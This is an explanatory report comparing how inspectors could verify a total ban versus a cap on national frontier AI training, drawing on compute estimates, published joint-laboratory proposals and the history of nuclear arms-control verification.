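# Verifying a total ban versus a cap on national frontier AI development

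## The two agreements that inspectors would have to check

A joint AI laboratory is an international body that would develop the most capable ("frontier") AI systems on behalf of its member states. Researchers have published several designs for one since 2023, and they disagree about what other laboratories should be allowed to do. In a monopoly design, only the joint laboratory may train frontier models, and a total ban applies to every other state and company. In a coexistence design, national and corporate laboratories continue to operate alongside it, perhaps with a limit on the size of their projects or perhaps only a duty to report them. Either agreement needs inspectors, because few governments will hold back their own laboratories without a way to tell whether their rivals are doing the same. Under a ban, inspectors would have to show that nobody outside the joint laboratory is training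 a frontier model, while under a cap or a reporting duty they would have to distinguish lawful training from unlawful training, sometimes inside the same building.

### Training, inference and computation

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. In a training run, computers feed the model enormous amounts of data and automatically adjust the weights, step by step, until the outputs improve. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it takes. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, which relates to FLOP as kilometres per hour relates to kilometres.

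Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), inference costs grow with the number of users in each country, while training is a large, concentrated expense that stays the same however many people use the result. Both activities run on the same equipment, which is a problem for inspectors. AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of these operations in parallel, can do either, and a data centre that serves customers this month can train a model next month.

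Inspectors could in principle track electricity, data or algorithms instead of computation. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, finds that electricity has too many other uses, and that stored data and algorithms take up very little physical space. AI chips are specialised, and frontier work needs thousands of them for months, so tracking their use intrudes less on people doing other things. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that every training method needs computation, whatever the model's design, so a limit on computation would still apply if the method changed. However, better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations, and Hausenloy and colleagues accept that their limit would have to come down over time.

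### How large a frontier run is in late 2026

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Its peak speed is roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, but chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. If a run achieves half the peak speed (50% utilisation), or 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, each H100-equivalent contributes about 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP a day, and a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 23 million chip-days. The peak speed and utilisation are both round numbers. Lower-precision arithmetic can double a chip's peak speed, and a badly organised run achieves much less than half of it, so these estimates are accurate to within about a factor of two.

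Training the largest known model took roughly 10^27 FLOP. *AI*, a newsletter article by Parekh (2026), relays New York Times figures that put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations, up from 18 quintillion for GPT-1 in 2018. This is an outside estimate, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* records that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. The hardware provides a rough check on the estimate. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip). These were Nvidia Blackwell chips, each with about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100, so OpenAI used the equivalent of something like 250,000 H100s. At half of peak speed, they would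 need about 93 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, which is consistent with the few months that frontier runs tend to last.

Frontier training runs will keep growing. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI computing, finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. (The largest run on its list is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the list does not yet include GPT-6 Astra.) PC Gamer also mentions plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for OpenAI's next training run. If those are again Blackwell chips and the run again lasts three months, it would use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

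All these figures cover only the final training run. Laboratories also use a great deal of computation on experiments beforehand, which a rule about single runs does not count. That computation can rise even when the final run uses less. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably used more in total when experiments are included.

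Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, holds the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s. Under the assumptions above, it could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about 33 days.

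### A laboratory with a monopoly

MAGIC is the plainest version of the monopoly design. Hausenloy and colleagues want advanced AI to be developed at only one facility in the world, which would be among the most secure on Earth and have no internet connection. They allow that a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories might work instead. The signatories would declare a global moratorium on all other training runs above a compute threshold, which the paper doesn't specify. Governments would order cloud-computing companies to block any larger run in their territory, and the signatories would verify one another's enforcement. To make the moratorium last, the signatories would also keep a directory of AI chips and refuse exports to states that stay out or fail to comply.

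Hausenloy and colleagues expressly leave aside the detailed rules that enforcement would need, which leaves a gap in the role they give cloud companies. A cloud company can police its customers, but a government that runs its own data centre or an AI developer that owns its chips has no supplier to refuse it service. These would need an outside check, and Hausenloy and colleagues say little about how one would operate.

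The other text, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is more concrete. This exploratory note by the philosopher William MacAskill contains a plain-English draft treaty for an organisation with the working name "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental body that built the first global satellite network. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to chip production. Members would receive votes according to their investment, with 52% for the United States and 15% shared among the other founders, and major decisions would need a two-thirds majority. The organisation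 would hire one or more existing AI companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Half of its data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to a switch to shut all the centres down.

The treaty's central threshold for inspectors is 10^27 FLOP. In MacAskill's summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty lets a member train a model above the threshold if the organisation approves the run and oversees it to make sure that the model does not gain the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way. This rule amounts to a total ban if the organisation almost never approves a run, and to a licensing system if it approves runs freely. States outside the organisation keep their "good standing", and with it a share of profits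 and access to AI-related trade, only if they have verifiably not tried to train above the threshold without permission. The inspectors' findings would therefore determine which of these states keep that access. The threshold is now about equal to the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, and the organisation may change it as algorithms improve.

Under either version of the ban, states and companies outside the laboratory would still own large stocks of chips physically capable of a forbidden run, and would have lawful reasons to use them. MAGIC would not restrict specialised systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection. Forethought's draft goes further and lists the right to buy frontier chips, "H100s or better", among the benefits of membership. Inspectors would therefore have to watch chips even under a ban on training.

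### A halt with its inspections written out

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the checks that a ban would need. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers AI far beyond human ability a threat to human survival. The paper proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt the advance of general AI everywhere, possibly for decades, without setting up a joint laboratory. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would be unrestricted.

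Intelligence services and police locate existing chips using sales records, power consumption, informants and short-notice inspections. The coalition tracks new chips from the few factories that make them. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility, an amount of hardware worth about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors at first have ongoing physical access to these facilities, and they begin by checking whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Because better algorithms would make the limits less effective, the agreement also restricts some AI research. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are used to monitor the people who could do this research, and Scher and colleagues put their number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

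Inspectors outside the joint laboratory would have to check nearly the same things under a halt as under a monopoly design, and Scher and colleagues name a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions. The important difference is that a halt makes every frontier run unlawful, so any trace of one points to a breach. Under a monopoly design, a violator could attribute chips, electricity or missing engineers to the joint laboratory's lawful run, and inspectors would need reliable accounts from the laboratory to rule that out.

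The two agreements differ far more in the scale of what inspectors must find. Scher and colleagues also assume 50% utilisation when they estimate the cost of training runs, and the same assumption can be used to convert each limit into a number of chips.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Where the figure occurs | H100-equivalents needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval and monitoring begin (Scher and colleagues) | about 3 |
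| 10^24 | Prohibition begins (Scher and colleagues) | about 260 |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (Epoch AI) | about 130,000 |
| 10^27 | Line in the draft treaty (Forethought); GPT-6 Astra (Parekh) | about 260,000 |

Under the MIRI draft, a group could keep at most 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. With that many, it would pass 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and take about four years to reach 10^24. Much of the draft's intrusiveness comes from these low limits. A monopoly design with a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than 10^24, could use the same methods without necessarily applying them as widely.

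### A laboratory beside others

The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025, describes a joint laboratory that would become another competitor in frontier AI development. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and equipment but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. They would pool chips, researchers and data in a few core facilities to avoid depending on American or Chinese models. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and the cluster it runs on about $20.6 billion, so they think hardly any such country could keep up by itself. For October 2025 they count 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take almost ten months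 on those 79,000. The European Union plans to have five sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, which would shorten that considerably.

The blueprint places no limit on anyone, so inspectors would have nothing to check. American and Chinese laboratories continue as before, and the members hope that a strong model of their own will give them more influence when others negotiate the rules. A coexistence design that needs verification has to take its rule from another source.

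*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the security journal War on the Rocks, describes a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China must each announce in advance any training run above a stated size. A run of that size would be legal only if its owner declared it and let the other side's monitors follow it. AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and request access to a site when it found a discrepancy. Daley does not include a joint laboratory, but under this rule one could declare its runs like everyone else.

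Daley describes warning as a weaker bargain than a cap on capability. It is attractive because neither side has to stop, but a state that expects a short lead to become permanent has no reason to give warning. He assumes that both sides have an interest in avoiding surprise, but does not try to show it. For simplicity, he considers only two countries, and he concedes that a real agreement would depend on the other states that host chips and cloud services. Negotiators who wanted more than a reporting rule could add a run-size cap, which limits the computation in any one training run, or an ownership cap, which limits the total computing power that one actor may hold.

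### Four things to verify

Whichever agreement the states sign, inspection starts from declarations, in which states and companies report the chips they hold and what they use them for. Baker and colleagues, who adapted their scheme from that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects civil nuclear sites, divide the work into four checks:

- Declared uses are true. A company might report a weather simulation while its chips train a language model.
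- Declared uses are permitted. A company might report an oversized run quite honestly and hope that nobody notices the missing approval.
- Declared sites have no undeclared use. An operator might account for 70% of what its chips did and keep quiet about the rest.
- There are no undeclared sites. A state might put chips in a building that appears on no list, or scatter them over many small ones.

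If all four hold, no forbidden large-scale use can have taken place, because every such use is either declared, undeclared at a known site, or undeclared at an unknown site. By "large-scale" Baker and colleagues mean thousands of advanced chips running for several months. A frontier run is far above that threshold, but the lower MIRI limits are well below it, so the scheme does not rule out violations of those limits.

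A state that cheats needs to evade only one check and will pick the easiest, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check would catch it. Excellent monitoring of declared data centres adds little if the state can hide a large enough cluster. A state can also split a violation across two checks. If the limit is 10^27 FLOP, it could take 6 × 10^26 from unrecorded time at declared sites and another 6 × 10^26 from a hidden one, exceeding the limit in total while staying under it on each check. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit, which would expose both parts in this case.

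How much each check matters depends on the type of agreement. Under a total ban, inspectors can easily tell whether a declared large training run is permitted, because none are allowed outside the joint laboratory. A violator will therefore declare the run as something else or not declare it at all. Under a run-size cap, inspectors have to measure declared runs, since two may look alike even though only one exceeds the limit. Under a pure reporting rule, declared runs of any size are lawful, so inspectors have little to check beyond whether the declarations are true and complete. The search for undeclared sites is the same under all three, as long as inspectors are looking for a run of the same size.

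## Writing a rule whose breach can be recognised

Inspectors can report a breach only if the rule forbids something they can observe. The best-known argument that a total ban meets this condition better than a cap dates from 1946 and concerns atomic energy. The United Nations had just set up a commission to bring atomic energy under international control, and the United States needed a policy to take to it. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and a board of consultants, largely scientists, under David Lilienthal worked on one (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*). Their findings came out in March 1946 and are known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

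### The argument of 1946

The consultants unanimously rejected the idea they had started from, which most people held at the time. Under it, nations would develop atomic energy for themselves and promise not to make bombs, and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. Part of the difficulty was technical, because producing atomic power and making a bomb involve many of the same steps. A uranium mine, for example, looks the same whatever its owner intends to do with the ore. Inspectors would therefore have to establish the purpose of an activity as well as its existence, at every stage from raw material to weapon, because the consultants thought no single stage offered a reliable enough check.

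The number of inspectors needed was also discouraging. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 for one diffusion plant, a factory that separates the kind of uranium used in bombs. They would have to check meters and accounts, and also keep track of where scientists, technologists and probably even students were working. The consultants doubted that anyone good enough for this job would want it, because it was largely auditing and looking for signs of bad faith. They also expected an agency that only inspected to fall behind the science, and so to miss any method of evasion it didn't know about. Foreign officials with special privileges would be prying into industrial secrets, and the consultants thought Americans would resent this as much as anybody.

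But their main objection was rivalry between nations. If every country may run reactors, each has reason to fear that another will divert the product to weapons. More inspectors would not remove the motive this fear creates for starting a secret programme.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should take over all the dangerous activities. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, and run the mines, the refineries, the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that separate uranium. Nobody else could lawfully do any of these things, so "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". If a government opened a mine, that would itself be a breach, a "red light" in the report's words, and other nations would not have to wait for evidence of misuse.

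One of their criteria for any plan was that it give warning early enough for other nations to act, and mining is the first step towards a bomb. They conceded that a determined state could camouflage any one illegal operation, but thought nobody could hide a whole programme, because it needs so many large and unusual operations. The Authority could also design its own plants to be easy to audit, and its staff would know what to look for because they did the same work themselves.

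Even so, the consultants would have let nations make radioactive isotopes, run small research reactors and eventually operate power reactors under licence. They expected these activities to need only modest inspection because they were relying on "denaturing", which meant contaminating nuclear fuel so that it would still run a reactor but would be hard to turn into a bomb. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, thought the public overestimated denaturing, and Wu notes that 25 years later nobody had demonstrated it in practice. The simple rule about illegal operations therefore depended on the least certain part of the plan, a technical method for making the remaining lawful operations safe. No one ever tested the scheme as a whole. The negotiators reported a stalemate in 1948, and the Soviet Union exploded its own atomic bomb the following year.

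### Does the argument carry over to AI?

A breach can be recognised more easily if the agreement outlaws large clusters of AI chips outside the joint laboratory, as well as large training runs. An unauthorised building with 100,000 AI chips would then be a breach in itself, like an unauthorised uranium mine. Inspectors who found it would not need to examine the software or trust the owner's account. The MIRI draft already has such a rule for small clusters, under which keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility is a breach whatever the chips are doing.

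The drawback is that the joint laboratory would have to run nearly all of the world's large-scale inference, or everyone else would have to do without it. Neither of the monopoly designs described above goes that far, since both would leave large stocks of chips outside the joint laboratory. Once a state may keep a large cluster to serve its own users, inspectors can't recognise a breach just by finding the cluster. They face the same problem as with the reactor that makes both electricity and plutonium. The operator of the New Carlisle data centre could serve customers for most of the year and still use the same chips to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month. Inspectors would need a reliable record of what those chips did throughout the year.

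One possible AI counterpart to denaturing is a proposal, mentioned by Baker and colleagues, to lock chips into "fixed sets" that could still run finished models but would be impractical for training. If the locks held, states could keep large locked clusters, and a large unlocked cluster would again be a breach in itself. But a state that could secretly undo the locks would have a stock of legally held chips ready for a prohibited training run, which was also the danger with denatured fuel.

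The line between training and inference is unclear. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, and producing this text counts as inference. Baker and colleagues therefore consider a simple division into training and inference too coarse to verify most of the rules they have in mind. A treaty would have to specify whether the computation used to produce training data counts towards the size of a training run. If it does not, a laboratory can shift much of the work to inference, which is lawful, and report it truthfully.

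The starting position is also worse than in 1946. The United States, which made the proposal, owned the large production plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge that the Authority was to take over. The consultants wrote that the sooner the Authority controlled raw materials, the better the chance of avoiding the more burdensome kinds of inspection. AI chips are already spread across many countries and owners. An agreement outlawing large clusters would have to begin by buying, moving or dismantling many of them, and until that was finished, inspectors would face large clusters that were still lawful.

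The consultants' point about expertise is stronger, though it supports any joint laboratory, not only one with a monopoly. People who train frontier models know how much computation a given ability requires, and they would notice if a better algorithm had made the legal threshold too high. In a coexistence design, though, they would be inspecting their employer's competitors. A company that would show its training records to a neutral agency might well refuse to show them to a rival's engineers. A monopoly removes most of this conflict because nobody outside the joint laboratory has a lawful frontier run to protect. Owners of inference clusters would still want to keep their customers' data private.

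The effect on rivalry is harder to assess. The consultants expected rivalry to fade once nations no longer competed in dangerous work, and a joint laboratory with a monopoly might have the same effect on states that trust it. But a state that feels shut out has a reason to cheat that it would not have under a cap, which would let it lawfully train its own models. Forethought's design reduces the gain from cheating by having the joint laboratory do much larger training runs than anyone else would attempt, so a violator that only just exceeded the threshold would still be well behind.

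### A ban above a stated size is a cap

"Frontier training" is too vague for an inspector to apply, so a ban needs a numerical threshold. Suppose one treaty bans training runs above 10^27 FLOP outside the joint laboratory, and another caps national runs at 10^27 FLOP. Under both, a national run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP is lawful and one of 1.1 × 10^27 is a breach. The inspectors need the same measurements and can make the same mistakes. If their estimates can be off by a factor of two, a run they put at 9 × 10^26 could be anything from 4.5 × 10^26 to 1.8 × 10^27 under either treaty.

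How easy an agreement is to verify therefore depends heavily on how many lawful training runs come close to the limit, not on whether it is called a ban or a cap. In a coexistence design with a cap, competing laboratories have strong commercial reasons to train up to the limit, so inspectors would have to measure many runs accurately. A monopoly design can set the limit low enough that few ordinary projects come near it, so even a run at half the limit is unusual and worth a visit. The drawback of a low limit is that inspectors have to find smaller breaches.

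The amount of computing equipment a state may lawfully keep matters at least as much as the training limit itself. With 260,000 H100-equivalents, a state could exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP in about three months. With a tenth as many, it would need about two and a half years, during which an inspector might notice the run or an employee might report it. A cap combined with tight limits on equipment could therefore be easier to verify than a ban on training that leaves large clusters in place.

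Agreements also differ in whether anyone outside the joint laboratory may exceed the threshold with permission. If nobody may, any run proven to have exceeded it outside the laboratory is a breach. Otherwise, inspectors also have to check whether the run had permission and kept to the conditions.

### A licence that depends on what a model can do

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" shows how easily a proposed ban can become a licensing rule when it is drafted as a treaty. The summary describes a full ban, and a narrower version has members stop training frontier models "for AI R&D", which would require inspectors to know what a model is for. But inspectors would have to apply the draft treaty, which permits training runs above the threshold with the organisation's approval and oversight.

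Checking whether a training run was approved is easy, since the organisation would have a record of its approvals. The voting rules are more troubling for the other members. The draft lists major decisions that need a two-thirds majority, such as choosing the company that develops AGI and deciding whether a non-member is in good standing. Approving a member's training run is not on the list, and all other decisions need only a simple majority of votes. With 52% of the votes, the United States could apparently approve an American company's run on its own. The other members' inspectors might then find a very large run in progress and have to record it as lawful.

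The second condition is much harder to verify, because inspectors must establish that the member is not giving its model the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". They cannot do this by counting chips or operations, since two training runs of equal size can produce models with different abilities. They would need tests of the model and access to it during training. They would also need an agreed meaning for "meaningfully", because much AI research is programming and any strong general model helps with it to some extent. A model may also become more capable after training, when its owner tunes it further or connects it to other software, so a test at the end of the run would not be enough.

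Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors can prove that a model scores below some mark on a particular test, someone still has to show that the test measures the danger that worried the negotiators.

The licences proposed in 1946 relied on physical features instead. For a national power reactor, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggested a design with no place to insert uranium or thorium and with structural parts of iron or lead that nobody could remove. An engineer could check the drawings and then inspect the reactor. An AI licence could likewise set conditions on the chips, the connections between them and the length of the training run, without requiring inspectors to assess the model's abilities. Such a licence would be easier to verify, but it would not directly control the ability that Forethought's draft is meant to prevent.

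### Which checks each rule needs

Baker and colleagues designed their four checks for broad rules about how AI is developed and used, and in an appendix they consider which checks a narrower rule could do without. A cap on ownership of computing power simplifies verification the most. An inspector asks each owner to declare its computing power, compares the total with the limit and then searches for large undeclared clusters. The inspector does not need to check what the chips are doing, because the rule does not restrict how they are used.

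A rule that covers only development needs more than this, but less than the full set. Inspectors need only establish how much computation went into development and how much went elsewhere, and then examine the development part closely. They do not have to confirm that every declared inference job matched its owner's description exactly. The table applies this reasoning to the four kinds of rule.

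| Rule | Declared uses are true | Declared uses are permitted | No undeclared use at declared sites | No undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Show that declared work is not frontier training | Simple: any declared frontier run is a breach | Needed | Needed |
| Run-size cap | Show that other work is not training, and measure the size of declared runs | Compare each run with the limit | Needed | Needed |
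| Ownership cap | Not needed | Compare declared holdings with the limit | Not needed | Needed |
| Reporting rule | Show that other work is not training, and check what owners declare about their runs | Nothing to check, since declared runs are lawful | Needed | Needed |

The total ban and the run-size cap differ only in the first two columns, and only if the ban has no exceptions. Under a licensing system like Forethought's, the second column of the first row would have to include each run's approval and each model's tests.

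A duty to report every run above a certain size is also a prohibition on unreported runs, which makes it harder to verify than it looks. Baker and colleagues find that when a rule only requires someone to carry out a task, an inspector only has to confirm that the task was done. To verify that there are no unreported runs, inspectors have to look for them at both known and unknown sites. They cannot rely on reports, because the state Daley worries about will not report the run with which it hopes to surprise its rival.

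The ownership cap comes closest to the consultants' "red light", since owning too many chips is itself the breach, and it can be part of a coexistence design as easily as a monopoly. But it controls less, because a state under the cap can train for longer, and several owners can pool their chips for a single run or rent them to one customer. To prevent pooling and renting from getting around the cap, negotiators would have to count pooled and rented chips as well as owned ones. Inspectors would then need to know who was using each cluster, which is part of the work the ownership cap was meant to avoid.

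### Two nuclear test bans

Nuclear powers have tried both a cap and a ban on the same activity. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to continue testing nuclear weapons underground, provided that no explosion exceeded 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Each side had to measure the yield of explosions that it already knew about. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions of any yield, so monitors have to detect every test, however small, and show that it was nuclear.

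At first the United States planned to check the 1974 limit from outside the Soviet Union by recording the seismic waves from each test and estimating its yield from their size. These estimates depend on the local rock, which American experts did not know well. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (1990), successive administrations judged the method inadequate, suspicions of Soviet violations grew, and the Senate did not consent to ratification. By 1990, with better estimates, the committee could rule out major violations. The record was still consistent with either full compliance or a few slight breaches, and the committee considered this uncertainty a sufficient reason to negotiate stricter checks.

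The two governments worked on these from November 1987 to May 1990, as President Bush told the Senate. Under the new protocol, each side could inspect the site of any test above 35 kilotons. Above 50 kilotons, it could also measure the shock wave in the ground beside the explosion, which generally gives a more accurate yield than distant seismic stations. Both thresholds were far below the legal limit of 150 kilotons. A violator previously only had to make a large explosion look like one of 150 kilotons, but now had to make it look like one of 35 to keep inspectors away. The committee considered how the Soviet Union might muffle a 300-kiloton test in an underground cavity, and concluded that digging the cavity would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

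The committee accepted that a test slightly above 150 kilotons might still leave the United States unsure, but American experts could think of no reason why the Soviet Union would want one. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the ratification, on 11 December 1990, to the success of the Joint Verification Experiments, in which each country measured an explosion at the other's test site.

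A run-size cap could use the same kind of trigger. Suppose the limit were 10^27 FLOP and inspectors had a right to follow every run above a quarter of that. A laboratory planning a run of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP would then have to hide nearly 10^27 FLOP to avoid inspection, whereas without that right it would only have to hide 0.2 × 10^27 to appear within the limit. The MIRI draft already has a similar range of run sizes that are lawful but need approval and monitoring.

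The comprehensive ban nearly became a threshold treaty as well. *Technical Issues in the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Ratification Debate* (Péczeli and Goodwin, 2020) describes how American agencies, including the Defense Department and the intelligence services, unanimously recommended a limit of 1 kiloton in April 1993, which they were confident they could verify. After the Washington Post reported the plan, senators and disarmament groups attacked it as a betrayal of the goal of ending tests. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary argued for a limit of zero, and President Clinton adopted it in August 1995.

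His administration then had to define "zero", which had no technical definition. State Department diplomats wrote one, under which the treaty prohibits any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. This rules out hydronuclear tests, in which a weapon containing little nuclear material briefly reaches such a reaction and releases about as much nuclear energy as a few grams or kilograms of explosive. The treaty's monitoring network was designed to detect explosions of about 1 kiloton, more than 100,000 times larger. Péczeli and Goodwin conclude that the best way to verify that no such reaction occurs is to have someone in the room during the experiment.

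Opponents in the Senate argued that Russia and China could hide small tests. They also doubted that Russia understood "zero" to exclude hydronuclear tests, although Russian and Chinese ambassadors had publicly accepted a ban without any threshold. Apart from verification, they disputed whether American weapons would stay reliable without testing. Supporters reasonably replied on verification that a test too small to detect would also be too small to change the military balance. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for the treaty, which needed 67 votes, and 51 voted against. The 1990 vote took place while relations with Moscow were improving quickly, and verification was not the only issue in 1999, so the two results do not prove that senators prefer a limit to a ban. But the move to zero replaced a rule that the agencies were confident they could check with one whose smallest breaches they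 could not detect, which gave opponents an argument they would not have had against a 1-kiloton limit.

Detection has improved since then, and by 2012 monitors could expect to detect a 90-ton explosion with 90% confidence in parts of Asia, Europe and North Africa. The argument about hidden tests continues. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated a nuclear test muffled by a cavity, a kind that China is alleged to conduct in secret. The 1996 treaty has still not entered into force.

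The comprehensive test ban does have the advantage that the consultants saw in 1946. Once monitors have identified a nuclear explosion, nobody needs to argue about whether it was 140 kilotons or 160. A ban on frontier training would have only part of this advantage because it would leave smaller runs lawful, so it resembles the 1-kiloton proposal more than the treaty that Clinton signed. Negotiators could drop the number and forbid "frontier training" outright, but they would then need a definition that every state read the same way and that inspectors could apply to a data centre. They may still come under pressure to drop the number, as the American government did in 1993, because a numerical limit openly permits everything below it.

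## Choosing the size of training run that inspectors must be able to find

The legal threshold is the size of training run above which a rule applies, such as 10^27 FLOP. The detection threshold is the smallest breach that inspectors can find reliably. Negotiators can choose any legal threshold, but the detection threshold depends on equipment, access and how well the violator hides the run. If the law forbids runs above 10^27 FLOP and inspectors reliably find only those above 3 × 10^27, a state can train at 2 × 10^27 with little risk of being caught. Its rivals will realise this and may feel obliged to do the same.

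One option is to permit training runs that inspectors can't detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests lawful because, as Scher and colleagues note, they were hard to detect. An AI treaty could likewise raise its legal threshold, but it would then allow more capable models. If the threshold isn't raised, inspectors will need better ways to find smaller runs.

### Seeing below the legal limit

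Even if the detection threshold equalled the legal limit, some breaches would escape. Because estimates can be off by a factor of two, a run just over the limit of 10^27 FLOP may look like 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the violator splits it evenly between a declared data centre and a hidden one, each half may look like 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. To catch such a violator, inspectors would have to notice and investigate runs of about a quarter of the legal limit.

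Inspectors also need time to stop a run after they find it. A run that takes 100 days to reach 10^27 FLOP passes a quarter of that on day 25, which leaves 75 days to visit the site and halt the training. If inspectors recognised the run only when it crossed the legal threshold, the model would already exist. Scher and colleagues want to stop a dangerous run well before that point, because governments would otherwise have to control how people use the finished model as well as how they train new ones.

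The range of runs that need approval in their own draft provides a wide margin of this kind. Inspectors who could find undeclared runs only above 10^23 FLOP would miss some breaches, but they would still find a group aiming for 10^24 FLOP once it had done a tenth of the computation.

### The reasons behind the numbers

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the fullest defence of any of these limits. Ideally, MIRI would limit what models can do, but developers learn that only after training, when it may be too late. MIRI limits FLOP instead because developers can estimate it before a run starts.

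Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. "Scaling laws" predict how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as its training grows, but they assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and nobody has a dependable way to tell from an error rate whether a model has dangerous abilities. MIRI therefore chose 10^24 FLOP as a precaution, though it calls the choice a gamble and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. A run of that size costs about a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two capable models from 2025, took about four and five times as much computation, respectively. MIRI set the limit below both partly because it expects any agreement to take a year or two to come into effect, and better algorithms would make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable in that time.

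Arms control has a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

The reasons for the lower limits are more practical. Hobbyists are unlikely to pass 10^22 FLOP by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Officials can also follow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to see whether somebody has found more efficient methods. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a finished model, for models older than the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but it can forbid large modifications.

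The limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unregistered clusters follows from these figures. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles each H100's speed from 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second and so halves both times. Their draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full one, so a developer can't stay under the limit by using lower-precision arithmetic.

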